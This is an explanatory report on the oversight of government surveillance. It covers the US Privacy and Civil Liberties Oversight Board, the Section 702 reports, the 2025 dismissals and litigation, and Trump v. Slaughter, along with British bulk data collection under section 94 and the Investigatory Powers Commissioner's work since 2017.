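Congress created the board in 2004 and placed it in the Executive Office of the President. Its members served "at the pleasure of the President" and worked under his general supervision. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) recounts that the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report to Congress. It cut a passage on antiterrorism programs that intelligence officials thought might intrude on civil liberties. Lanny Davis, one of the five members, resigned over the edits. In July 2007 he told a House subcommittee that independent oversight was impossible while the White House treated the members as its own staff.

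The next month Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency within the executive branch. The new law dropped the language about members serving at the president's pleasure and the board working under his supervision. It gave members six-year terms, required the Senate to confirm all five instead of only the chairman and vice chairman, and required the president to choose them for their expertise, without regard to party. But Congress didn't include a provision, as it had for many other agencies, that let the president fire members only for good cause. That omission became the main issue in court eighteen years later.

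### Years without a quorum

The board needs three members for most of its official work, and it has often had fewer.

| Period without a quorum | Reason | What Congress did about Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to August 2012 | No members | Created it in July 2008 |
| January 2017 to October 2018 | Departures | Renewed it in January 2018 |
| Part of 2021 to February 2022 | Departures | Nothing |
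| Since January 2025 | Dismissals | Let it lapse in June 2026 |

These gaps add up to more than eight of the nineteen years since Congress rebuilt the board. Before 2025, they arose because presidents of both parties were slow to nominate members and the Senate was slow to confirm them. Even under a rule against dismissals, a president who dislikes the board could therefore disable it by leaving seats empty until too few members remain.

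### Three reports on Section 702

The board published its first report on Section 702 in July 2014, six months after its report on the phone records. The same five members had split over the phone records but mostly agreed about Section 702. They found the core of the program lawful, valuable and clearly authorized by Congress. They didn't consider it bulk collection, because the government has to choose individual foreign targets. They also thought it would make a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", since the law forbids comprehensive monitoring of any American.

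The privacy board's doubts concerned "about" collection and searches for information about Americans, and it mostly recommended tighter rules. It wanted NSA and CIA analysts to write down why a search for information about an American was likely to find foreign intelligence, and the agencies adopted this requirement. Two members, David Medine and Patricia Wald, also wanted the FISA Court to approve such searches but couldn't get a third vote.

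By September 2023 the FBI's years of improper searches had come to light, and none of the 2014 members remained on the board. It split three to two, with Williams and Richard DiZinno dissenting. The majority were the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, the computer scientist Edward Felten, and the lawyer Travis LeBlanc. *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) quotes their warning that the program "poses significant privacy and civil liberties risks" and collects a substantial amount of Americans' communications. The majority still wanted Congress to renew it, but with a judge reviewing searches for Americans except in cases such as emergencies.

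In April 2024, an amendment requiring warrants for these searches, similar to the majority's main proposal, failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress instead required FBI supervisors or lawyers to approve the searches. The 2023 report had little direct effect on this issue, but it gave supporters of a warrant requirement a detailed official account to cite, written by people who had seen the classified files.

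The third report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), came out on April 2, 2026, 18 days before Section 702 was due to expire. The board's staff wrote it, and Williams is the only member named on it. According to a footnote, the board had a quorum when it approved the project in December 2024, but no board with a quorum voted on the finished report. The staff relied on a policy for operating without a quorum, which the board had adopted in October 2024 while it still had one.

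They considered only what had changed since 2023. They concluded that the country "is safer with it than without it" and that the 2024 reforms seemed to be working. As evidence of the program's value, they reported that 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained NSA information from Section 702, up from 59 percent the year before. These figures show that officials use the information constantly, but they don't show how often officials could have got it another way.

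The 2026 report has no chapter of recommendations, but the staff did suggest that the program might be making too little use of its data. They worried that FBI agents were searching too little, and they thought the checks on foreigners applying to travel to the United States might not be doing what Congress had wanted. They did not call for judges to review searches for Americans. Their favorable findings didn't persuade Congress to pass a long renewal, and Congress instead passed a brief extension in April and then let the law lapse.

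### Whether the 2026 report was independent

Critics objected mainly that the report came from Williams, the board's only remaining member. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, called it "a BethCLOB report", a play on Williams's first name and the board's initials, PCLOB. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union thought nobody should take it seriously, and Senator Ron Wyden accused Williams of asking Trump for more warrantless spying. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* includes all three reactions and a board spokesperson's reply that the board was still producing "professional staff reports" under rules that a full quorum had adopted. Trump had also appointed Williams to a senior Justice Department post in his first term.

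The Volokh Conspiracy praised the report as a "fount of information" about how the 2024 reforms were working. This defends the report's contents more than its independence, but the contents also matter. The staff published figures that were awkward for the government. The FBI's "sensitive" searches, which use terms connected with groups such as politicians, journalists and religious organizations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The staff's main finding about the FBI also agreed with the inspector general's review from the previous October.

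The stronger objection is that a report by one member's staff lacks an opposing view. Trump had dismissed the entire 2023 majority and kept one of the two dissenters. The board's earlier disputes are useful partly because readers can compare the two sides, as with Rachel Brand's dissent on the phone records. Congress requires the board's regular reports to include minority views, but in 2026 no other member was left to dissent. A colleague who favored warrants would probably have asked why sensitive searches had nearly quadrupled, and might have questioned the staff's reliance on the government's account of which companies it was forcing to help.

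The staff's summary cites the FISA Court's March 2025 opinion as evidence of progress at the FBI. But 16 days before the staff published it, the court had issued a newer opinion, still secret, in which it reportedly faulted the agencies' search filters.

Courts have relied on the board too. The appeals court that rejected the phone-records program in 2015 agreed with the board's reading of Section 215, and the appeals judges in Hasbajrami took much of their description of Section 702 from the board's 2014 report. Outsiders who want to check the Section 702 program themselves have poorer options. The Cato Institute sued in 2024 for records of violations. Tuccille reports that the FBI has acknowledged 39,650 pages that may be relevant and planned to release the first 128 in August 2026.

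### The dismissals in court

On January 21, 2025, a White House personnel official emailed the three Democrats, asking them to resign within two days and giving no reason. Felten and LeBlanc, whom Trump had nominated in his first term, did not resign. Six days later they were locked out of their board email accounts. When LeBlanc asked for a copy of the president's order, the official answered, "This email serves as the Presidential action."

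The two men sued in February. Their case went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone searches in 2009 while serving on the FISA Court. The government didn't claim it had cause to fire them. Walton therefore had to decide whether Congress had limited the president's power to remove board members and, if so, whether the Constitution allowed that limit.

Felten and LeBlanc admitted that the law doesn't explicitly limit the president's power to remove members, but argued that the changes of 2007 implied a limit. Congress had moved the board out of the president's office, deleted the language saying members served at his pleasure, set fixed terms, and capped the number of members from one party. It had also given the board the job of reviewing the executive branch and reporting to Congress. Walton agreed on May 21, 2025. He wrote that a president's unlimited power to fire members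 would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. He declared the dismissals void and ordered the board to treat both men as members.

The government argues that the president can remove anyone he appoints unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. It says Congress has written removal limits into many laws and could easily have put one in this law. Congress deleted a sentence saying that members serve at the president's pleasure, but the government argues that this doesn't forbid him to fire them, since he would have that power without the sentence. A White House spokesman, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), added that the Constitution lets the president remove people who "exercise his executive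 authority".

Three judges on the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended Walton's order on July 1, about six weeks after he issued it. They explained in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that the government would probably win. The Supreme Court has occasionally read a removal limit into a law that didn't state one, but only for officials who decide cases, such as the members of a commission that ruled on war claims, while the privacy board only analyzes and advises. Felten and LeBlanc had pointed out that firing them left the board without a quorum. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard the same argument about a labor board and had still refused to keep that board's fired member in office during the litigation.

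Walton's reading fits the history better. Congress had just seen the White House rewrite the board's report, so it is hard to believe that Congress wanted presidents to remain free to fire its members at will when it rebuilt the board. But the precedents favor the appeals judges' reading, because they require clear language from Congress and give little weight to its probable intent.

The full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, twenty states and Arizona's legislature backed the government in the appeal itself. Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting the dismissed board members. The court then put the case on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a bigger one.

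### The Supreme Court's decision on the FTC

The bigger case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, a president could remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court had upheld the same statute in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner.

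On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, but that he needs others to help him exercise it. Roberts argued that these officials must answer to the president, and that they don't if he can't fire them. He found support in the first Congress's debates of 1789 and in a 1926 decision about a fired postmaster. He concluded that the FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, sues companies and decides cases against them. The Court overruled what remained of the 1935 precedent, except for the observation that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" may fall outside the rule.

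Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, summarizes her main objections. She argued that the Constitution doesn't mention a power to remove officials and that Congress has been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. In a separate case the same day, the Court had upheld removal protections for the Fed's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition".

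The privacy board's case could resume once *Slaughter* was decided. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the members' lawyer again relied on the 2007 changes before an appeals court panel in November. No ruling has been reported since.

A court victory for Felten and LeBlanc would no longer be enough to restore the board's quorum. Felten's term had less than a week left when Trump fired him, and the law would have let him stay on only until January 29, 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. If the judges reinstated LeBlanc and Williams was still serving, the board would have two of the three members it needs.

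### The inspectors general

The law on inspectors general is clearer, but it didn't protect them either. A president may remove an inspector general for any reason, but since 2022 he has had to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. In January 2025 the White House dismissed about seventeen inspectors general by email, effective immediately. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, who sits on the same court as Walton, found that Trump had broken the law. But she declined to reinstate them, because he could give the required notice, wait 30 days and fire them again.

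The notice rule is meant to give Congress time to object before an inspector general leaves. Congress gains very little from it if a president ignores the rule and the only consequence is a ruling months later that he should have followed it.

Trump spared the inspectors general at the Justice and Homeland Security departments, whose offices have done much of the work on surveillance. Nine months after the dismissals, the Justice Department's office published its review of FBI searches and would not say the bureau's problems were solved. In 2026 both offices can still audit their departments and publish unwelcome findings. But whoever runs them knows that the president removed many other inspectors general in a single evening and, although he lost in court, didn't have to reinstate any of them.

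### What the ruling leaves open

Because *Slaughter* concerned a powerful regulator, it doesn't settle whether Congress may protect members of a purely advisory body from removal. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Court's test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The privacy board doesn't do this, since it can't write rules, bring lawsuits or issue its own subpoenas. Congress could therefore pass a law expressly allowing the president to remove members only for cause, and would have a respectable argument that the law is constitutional.

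The government could reasonably argue that investigating the executive branch from inside it is itself executive work, and a court might agree. The existing statute places the board within the executive branch, and the appeals judges noted that its members report only to the president.

For now, in the appeals court's view, the board's members have no implied protection from removal because they don't decide cases. They might still be eligible for explicit protection because they don't enforce anything.

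The ruling does not threaten the FISA Court's judges, because they are federal district judges with life tenure and the president can't fire them. (The justices left open the status of certain specialized courts whose judges serve fixed terms, such as the Tax Court.) But the FISA Court learns about violations mainly from the Justice Department, and the president can replace the department's leaders. The Congressional Research Service says *Slaughter* leaves unclear whether the president can also directly remove lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head, and how the decision affects ordinary civil servants' job protections. People at those levels did much of the detailed checking described so far.

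Congress could also put an overseer in its own branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts's remark that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". The president couldn't dismiss such an overseer. But it couldn't order an agency to stop anything, and it would depend on that agency for access to classified files, which the privacy board has a legal right to see.

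The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules among the ways Congress might still restrain agencies, because the Senate could then stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members. That makes sense for a regulator like the FTC, where inaction limits the government's power. A quorum rule has the opposite effect on an oversight board, since the surveillance continues while the board can't vote. The October 2024 policy let the privacy board's staff finish work already under way, but it couldn't replace the votes and dissents of the missing members.

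## British bulk data collection before the 2016 Act

Britain had surveillance commissioners the whole time its intelligence agencies were secretly collecting phone and internet records in bulk. GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, first obtained such records under a minister's order in 1998. One commissioner learned of the practice in 2004, but the government didn't admit it to the public until November 2015.

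### A clause written for landlines

Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 allowed a minister to give phone companies "directions of a general character" that he thought "requisite or expedient" for national security or foreign relations. The section didn't mention customer records. A company had to obey, and the minister could forbid it to tell anyone. He had to lay a copy of each direction before Parliament unless he thought disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or someone's commercial interests.

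In 1984 phone companies had few records to hand over. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), landlines were the only commercial phone service, and dial-up internet didn't arrive until 1992. Companies kept subscribers' details and the call records needed for billing. The tribunal supposed that GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service, might have wanted these records to catch Soviet spies and Northern Irish terrorists.

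By the 2000s, company records could show who had contacted whom, when and how, online as well as by phone, and where their phones were, but still not what anyone said or wrote. After the September 11 attacks, GCHQ asked for a broad set of directions, and the Foreign Secretary made them on November 29, 2001. Each direction covered all communications on a company's networks, though GCHQ said it would request only the data it needed. From 2005, MI5 also received records under the Home Secretary's directions. It put them in a database and generally kept them for a year.

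The legal purpose was still national security, but the collection now covered many people whom nobody suspected of anything. The agencies could also use the data for other purposes later, because a 2008 law lets each agency use information it obtained for one of its functions in any of its others. The functions of GCHQ and MI5 include helping to fight serious crime.

Parliament had meanwhile created a more detailed system for obtaining communications data in the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, in which a senior official sent the company a notice that lasted a month unless renewed. Privacy International, the campaign group that later sued, argued that the agencies couldn't use section 94, a vague clause from 1984, to get around these rules. The tribunal disagreed, because the 2000 act expressly preserved other powers to obtain information. Parliament had also kept section 94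 in 2003, when it changed its test from "requisite or expedient" to "necessary" and required directions to be proportionate.

This is a sound reading of the statutes, but the members of Parliament who kept the clause in 2000 and 2003 didn't know how ministers were using it. The American government's claim that Congress had endorsed the phone-records program by extending Section 215 had the same problem.

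### Large files about ordinary people

The agencies also held bulk personal datasets, which are files of personal information too large to go through by hand. Most of the people in them are of no intelligence interest. MI5 acknowledged having travel, passport, financial and commercial files, as well as telephone directories. The agencies bought some datasets, got others from government departments, and acquired some covertly. They said they had never held a dataset of medical records, though medical details might appear in other files.

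Suppose MI5 hears that a man named Daniel, who flew to Istanbul last week, is trying to buy guns. Analysts can compare travel records with passport records to work out which Daniel it is, but only if they already hold the records of many other travelers. An MI5 witness argued that this was less intrusive than it sounded, because a computer did the searching and staff never saw the records that didn't match. But the government accepted that combining datasets can increase the intrusion. A phone directory reveals little about someone on its own, but much more when combined with records of the person's travel and finances.

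No statute set rules for these datasets. The agencies relied on their general powers to gather information and didn't need ministers' approval to acquire a dataset. The Foreign Secretary told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that there was "not a formal process" by which ministers had looked at the datasets of GCHQ and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, although he had asked for reports on them twice a year.

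In an internal policy of October 2010, MI5 rated its bulk financial data a high corporate risk because there was "no public expectation" that it would have such data. It predicted that press coverage would be "unfavourable and probably inaccurate". The public saw this document only because Privacy International's lawsuit forced the agencies to disclose their files.

### What the commissioners knew

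Two commissioners divided the oversight. The Interception of Communications Commissioner had a legal duty to review interception and other powers under the 2000 act, but had no such duty for section 94. The Intelligence Services Commissioner reviewed the agencies' other activities. Until 2015, any oversight of section 94 or the datasets by either commissioner was informal.

| From | Commissioner | What he did |
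|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Interception (Swinton Thomas) | Advised on section 94, but reviewed no directions |
| 2006 | Interception (Thomas, then Paul Kennedy and Anthony May) | Reviewed how staff used the records |
| About 2011 | Intelligence services (Mark Waller) | Reviewed datasets and section 94 records twice a year |
| October 2015 | Interception (Stanley Burnton) | Began the first full review of section 94 |

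In 2004 Thomas thought that collecting and storing communications records didn't engage the right to privacy unless somebody looked at them. This may partly explain why the early checks focused on access. The interception commissioners received lists of the directions, but they didn't examine whether ministers had good reason to issue them or how long the agencies kept the data. *Bulk Communications Data*, a chapter of the interception commissioner's report for 2016, describes the earlier work as limited oversight of MI5's use of one set of directions.

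Waller did more. He obtained a list of all the personal datasets the agencies held, checked their reasons for keeping them, and asked how they prevented misuse. He considered this last check the most important part of his job. He also looked at the section 94 directions and the use of the records, though he didn't audit them in detail. He reported on the datasets only in confidential annexes, so the public couldn't learn from his work that they existed.

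The first public sign of oversight of section 94 directions was a short passage in IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* (2015). The commissioner, Anthony May, disclosed that the Prime Minister had recently asked him to oversee the directions, and said he hoped Parliament would give the job a legal basis. He had agreed on condition that he got more staff.

### The government's admission

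The Intelligence and Security Committee revealed the personal datasets in March 2015. Privacy International sued over them in June and added section 94 to its case in September. On November 4, the government admitted that it used section 94 for bulk collection when it presented the draft bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act. It also published rules for handling both kinds of data. The committee and the commissioners had secretly known about the section 94 collection before the government admitted it.

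Burnton published his *Review of Directions given under section 94 of the Telecommunications Act* (2016) the following July. He found that the Foreign Secretary's directions described far more data than GCHQ wanted, and recommended that each direction specify the data. He also criticized the lack of codified procedures and of a proper list of directions. But he concluded that the agencies now had comprehensive procedures to ensure they collected and used the records only for their lawful functions. Statewatch's *UK: Mass surveillance mandated in secret* links to a Guardian article that reported fifteen bulk-collection directions in force.

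The government told Parliament that the review provided "rigorous and independent oversight", in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2016). In *New Report By The Interception Of Communications Commissioner Office Questions Lawfulness*, Privacy International called the review the first criticism of these powers by an independent statutory body. Both descriptions seem fair. The review was serious, but it came eighteen years after the first direction. Both agencies have since set up central records giving the date of each direction, the minister who issued it and the company it covers, according to IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* for 2016.

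### Unlawful until published

In its main judgment, on October 17, 2016, the tribunal held that section 94 was a valid basis for bulk collection in British law, but that the agencies also had to satisfy Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any interference with that right must be "in accordance with the law", which means that people must be able to foresee in general terms what the state may do, and that there must be effective safeguards against abuse.

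The government argued that people could have foreseen the collection because they already knew that the agencies obtained communications data by other means, and because section 94 was worded broadly enough to cover bulk records. The tribunal replied that public knowledge of interception under warrants was "a long way" from public knowledge of these programs. The agencies had internal rules but hadn't published them or even indicated that they existed. The tribunal also found it hard to see how the public could have foreseen something that ministers hadn't explained to Parliament.

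The government's other defense was that the commissioners had supervised the agencies effectively without a statute requiring it. The tribunal accepted that informal supervision could be enough. It was satisfied with Waller's work on the personal datasets but not with the supervision of section 94, because that work was fragmented between the two commissioners.

The tribunal therefore ruled that the personal datasets had breached Article 8 until March 12, 2015, when the parliamentary committee described them publicly, and that the section 94 system had breached it until November 4, 2015. Secrecy alone would have been enough to make both systems unlawful. The tribunal accepted that both were lawful after those dates, even though the agencies went on collecting the same kinds of data. It added that people with no reason to think anyone had examined their records wouldn't necessarily have a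 claim of their own.

### "If requested to do so by GCHQ"

The tribunal had to revise part of this ruling less than two years later. The Foreign Secretary's directions typically required a company to supply data "if requested to do so by GCHQ". Only the minister had the power to issue directions, so Privacy International asked whether the minister or GCHQ had been choosing the data.

In June 2017 a GCHQ witness said that the Foreign Secretary had always made the choice and that officials' part had been "purely formal". The Investigatory Powers Tribunal asked for more detail, and in December the witness made substantial corrections. Under cross-examination in February 2018, he said he hadn't fully read the relevant file and had relied on colleagues. *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2018), the tribunal's judgment, calls this surprising, since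 GCHQ had apparently compiled the file for Burnton's review in 2015.

The documents showed that GCHQ agreed with companies on what data they would supply, often under a direction that covered much more. In December 2009, for example, officials asked the Foreign Secretary for a direction covering two sets of data. He signed one covering every communication on the company's networks. GCHQ then told the company orally what it wanted, so the company had no written limit to check the request against.

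The government then changed its argument, claiming that the Foreign Secretary could order a company to make all its records available and let GCHQ take what it needed, since permission for the whole included permission for any part. The tribunal rejected this because in most cases nobody had told the Foreign Secretary that GCHQ needed all the records, so he had no basis for finding such an order necessary. It ruled that most of the relevant directions made between November 2001 and November 2012 were unlawful. They had handed the Foreign Secretary's power to GCHQ and, on paper, had given it a "carte blanche".

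The tribunal found no evidence that GCHQ had used that freedom to take data beyond what it had described to the Foreign Secretary, who had approved any changes since about 2010 and received six-monthly reviews from 2014. But many of the unlawful directions stayed in force until October 14, 2016, when the Foreign Secretary replaced them with more specific ones. By then the government had seen a draft of the first judgment, which came out three days later. Because the unlawful directions had stayed in force so long, the tribunal withdrew its finding that the section 94 system had been lawful since November 2015.

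The tribunal canceled none of the directions and granted no other remedy. It reasoned that GCHQ had obtained only data it could lawfully have requested, that the companies had obeyed in good faith, and that identifying the unlawful directions would reveal secrets. These are reasonable grounds for not punishing the companies or disrupting GCHQ's work, but as a result the government faced very few consequences for years of unlawful orders.

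The case also exposed gaps in the commissioners' knowledge. Burnton had reported that the Foreign Secretary approved each change to the data GCHQ requested, but the tribunal found that this hadn't been required before 2010. GCHQ had made five other serious errors in its evidence, which it later corrected. The tribunal acknowledged that if GCHQ had given the commissioners the same wrong information, they hadn't been working from "a complete and accurate picture". It still considered Burnton's oversight effective because he had recommended more specific directions. This seems generous, since he had noticed that the directions were too broad, but cross-examination by Privacy International's lawyers helped establish how much GCHQ had been deciding for itself. The tribunal wrote that the public owed those lawyers a debt of gratitude.

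The tribunal's members disagreed about whether the agencies could lawfully share bulk data with foreign partners. The government would neither confirm nor deny that the agencies shared it, so the tribunal assumed for the sake of argument that they might. Three members found the safeguards adequate, and two dissented for reasons given in a secret judgment.

### The Investigatory Powers Act 2016

Parliament passed the act in late 2016, within weeks of the first judgment. Unlike in 2000 and 2003, members of Parliament knew what they were authorizing. The act legalized an expansion that had begun eighteen years earlier, allowing the agencies to continue both kinds of bulk collection but requiring warrants under the double lock.

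The government had a strong case that the powers were useful. It told the tribunal that about 5 percent of GCHQ's original intelligence reports relied at least partly on section 94 data. In August 2016 David Anderson, the barrister who later reviewed the act, reported a "proven operational case" for both kinds of bulk data, including in work against terrorism, child sexual abuse and organized crime. The tribunal agreed in 2018, after reading secret evidence, that GCHQ had needed the section 94 records it collected. Outsiders can't check that evidence, but Anderson and the tribunal were independent of the agencies.

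The usefulness of the data didn't justify hiding its collection from Parliament and the public. The agencies kept using section 94 after the government admitted the practice, and in 2018 the tribunal found that collection under the new directions was still necessary and proportionate. Ministers could probably have disclosed the practice much earlier while keeping the companies' names and technical details secret.

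The act also replaced the two commissioners with a single office, IPCO, and required the agencies to give it any information it needed to do its job.

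## The UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner since 2017

IPCO began work in September 2017 under its first commissioner, Adrian Fulford, a senior judge. Brian Leveson, a retired appeal judge, succeeded him in 2019. IPCO sees far more than the earlier commissioners did, and its inspectors have found breaches that nobody had reported to them. But MI5 has twice given IPCO false assurances about serious failures, and IPCO relied on those assurances both times.

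### One warrant through the double lock

Suppose MI5 suspects that a man in Leeds is planning an attack and wants to listen to his calls. Its officers write an application explaining who he is, what they expect to learn, why a less intrusive method won't do, and whose private conversations they will probably overhear. They also have to mention if he may be talking to his lawyer. The Home Secretary then decides whether the warrant is necessary for national security and the intrusion is proportionate.

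If the Home Secretary agrees, a Judicial Commissioner reviews the decision. The 2016 act requires the commissioner to apply the principles of judicial review, which British courts use to check whether officials have acted lawfully. In judicial review, a judge doesn't usually ask whether she would have made the same choice. However, the act also requires commissioners to take enough care to protect privacy, and British judges look harder at proportionality when human rights are at stake. The wording therefore allows either a light review or a searching one.

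The commissioner can approve the warrant, ask for more information or refuse. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the Home Secretary can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide. If he refuses too, MI5 can't begin. In an urgent case the Home Secretary can issue the warrant first, but a commissioner must review it within three working days and can order MI5 to destroy what it has collected.

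IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) shows that 264 of that year's 3,058 interception warrants were urgent. Another 565 urgent warrants, out of 3,028, were for targeted equipment interference, which mostly means hacking phones and computers.

The double lock covers a small part of British surveillance. Public bodies obtained 363,656 warrants and authorizations in 2024, and 95 percent of them were for communications data, such as lists of calls. IPCO's civil servants, not its judges, decide most of those requests. The judges made about 7,200 decisions with the power to refuse, roughly 2 percent of the total, and refused 13 times.

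| Request in 2024 | Considered by a judge | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Interception warrants | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hacking warrants | 3,036 | 8 |
| Bulk personal dataset warrants | 159 | 1 |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 |
| Other requests | 817 | 0 |

### Inspections

IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Its inspectors read files and interview staff. Members of its panel of technical experts joined several inspections, including those of MI5 and GCHQ. The six senators who wrote to Judge Collyer in the "about" dispute wanted the FISA Court to have similar technical help.

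IPCO has also had to insist on its right to see documents. In November 2023 IPCO inspectors at the Foreign Office noticed that applications for certain intelligence operations cited assessments the inspectors hadn't seen. The Foreign Office refused to show them the assessments, and the Foreign Secretary upheld the refusal in July 2024. No public body had previously refused IPCO a document. After a change of government, Leveson made a formal demand under his legal powers, and the Foreign Office handed over the assessments in September.

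Another inspection in 2023 found that MI5 had arranged for companies to hand over information voluntarily, and that some of these companies were partly telecommunications operators. Under the official code of practice, agencies were not to invite operators to disclose communications data by relying on exemptions from data-protection law. MI5 and GCHQ argued that the companies needed no exemption, because the statutes allowing the agencies to receive information gave customers enough notice. Leveson considered it "wholly unrealistic" to expect customers to learn this from complex legislation, and ruled that both agencies had made an error.

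But he also accepted that the rule was close to unworkable, because an agency often can't know in advance whether a company collected particular data as a telecommunications operator. The government removed the paragraph from the code in June 2025, within about two years of the inspectors finding a practice that the agencies hadn't recognized as a breach.

A smaller case involved the housing ministry, which in 2022 and 2023 was investigating building owners who hadn't replaced unsafe cladding. Its contractors used intermediaries with a false cover story to get information from 17 people in the property business. Legally, the ministry was running covert human sources, as MI5 and the police do, but it had no procedures for this and no official with the power to authorize it. Staff raised concerns in July 2023, and the ministry reported itself to IPCO in October, a year after the first operation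 began. It has since given up all intelligence gathering except from open sources.

### Errors and the people they affect

Public bodies report most errors to IPCO themselves. The three intelligence agencies reported 333 in 2024, up from 222 the year before. Much of the increase came from MI5's use of bulk personal datasets. Errors there rose from 43 to 113 after MI5 began closer checks of the reasons staff gave for examining the data. Most of these errors were typing mistakes.

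If a public body makes a serious error, the Commissioner must inform the person affected if he considers it in the public interest to do so. That person can then go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Under the act, an error is serious only if it caused the person significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of their human rights isn't enough by itself. Mistakes by phone companies don't count.

IPCO found no serious errors in 2024, so it notified nobody. It investigated nine possible serious errors involving communications data, in which police officers trying to help someone in danger had gone to the wrong address. It decided that the people living there hadn't suffered significant harm. That may be right, but because the threshold is high, a year without serious errors can include plenty of unlawful intrusion. For example, MI5 reviewed its covert cameras that year after one error and found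 ten more cases in which a camera had kept taking pictures without permission or MI5 had been slow to cancel the authorization.

### MI5's data stores

MI5 keeps material collected under warrants on computer systems that its staff can search and copy from. The law requires it to limit access and copying, and to delete material once it no longer has a good reason to keep it. On some important systems MI5 couldn't do this reliably, partly because it didn't know exactly what they held. MI5 was breaking rules rather than expanding its mission. The billing office that kept license-plate records too long did the same on a much smaller scale.

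MI5's failings in handling data went back to late 2014, but it didn't explain them to IPCO until February 2019. By then IPCO's judges had approved many warrants on the understanding that MI5 would handle the resulting data lawfully. Inspectors had been free to examine the systems since 2017, but they learned of the problem from MI5.

Fulford sent inspectors to MI5 in March 2019. On April 5, he concluded that MI5 had held and handled data unlawfully and had given his judges assurances it should never have made. He said its use of warranted data was, in effect, in "special measures", and warned that his judges would need more convincing than usual before approving new warrants. But he let the judges keep approving warrants while MI5 fixed the problems. Judge Walton had made a similar choice about the NSA's phone records in 2009.

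The public first heard of the problem in May 2019, in a short statement by the Home Secretary, Sajid Javid. A lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty revealed more details the next month. Liberty and Privacy International later took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled on January 30, 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019. The tribunal also found that successive Home Secretaries had issued warrants unlawfully from December 2016, because they had failed to make adequate inquiries into MI5's compliance.

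The tribunal did not quash any warrants or order MI5 to delete any data, because it thought doing so would harm national security. MI5 had to repair its systems, but it could keep using material it had stored unlawfully. The minister's half of the double lock had also failed. The Home Secretary is supposed to test MI5's claims before a judge sees them, but for more than two years nobody in that office pressed MI5 hard enough.

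The case also shows that error statistics can miss serious violations. MI5 reported 75 errors in 2018, while it was still breaking the law on a large scale without telling IPCO.

In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to account for laptops, tablets and USB sticks that might hold data obtained with covert powers. Both agencies were unable to find a considerable number of them. Some of the missing devices may have held top-secret material, though most were encrypted or protected by a PIN. The agencies have since introduced better tracking.

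### The false evidence about agent X

An MI5 informant known publicly as X, a violent neo-Nazi, used his role to frighten and control his girlfriend, "Beth". In 2020 an MI5 officer told a BBC journalist that X was an agent, hoping to stop the journalist from running a story about X's extremism. MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is an agent. It later told the courts that it had kept to this policy, which helped it withhold evidence from Beth when she brought a claim against it.

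In a statement on the case, IPCO (2025) says it hadn't reviewed X's file before MI5 wrote to it in January 2022 about the BBC's interest. Its inspectors examined the case in detail that August and correctly concluded from the records that MI5 had told the BBC about X. They also found serious problems with MI5's record keeping and its attention to the safety of people around X. MI5 received a draft of their report in February 2023 and firmly denied the disclosure.

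In December 2023 Leveson explained to MI5 why the inspectors' finding was reasonable and asked for documents showing otherwise. MI5 had none from the time, but sent him evidence it had prepared for the High Court. IPCO then removed the finding. Its final report, in March 2024, still criticized MI5 for failing to keep proper records.

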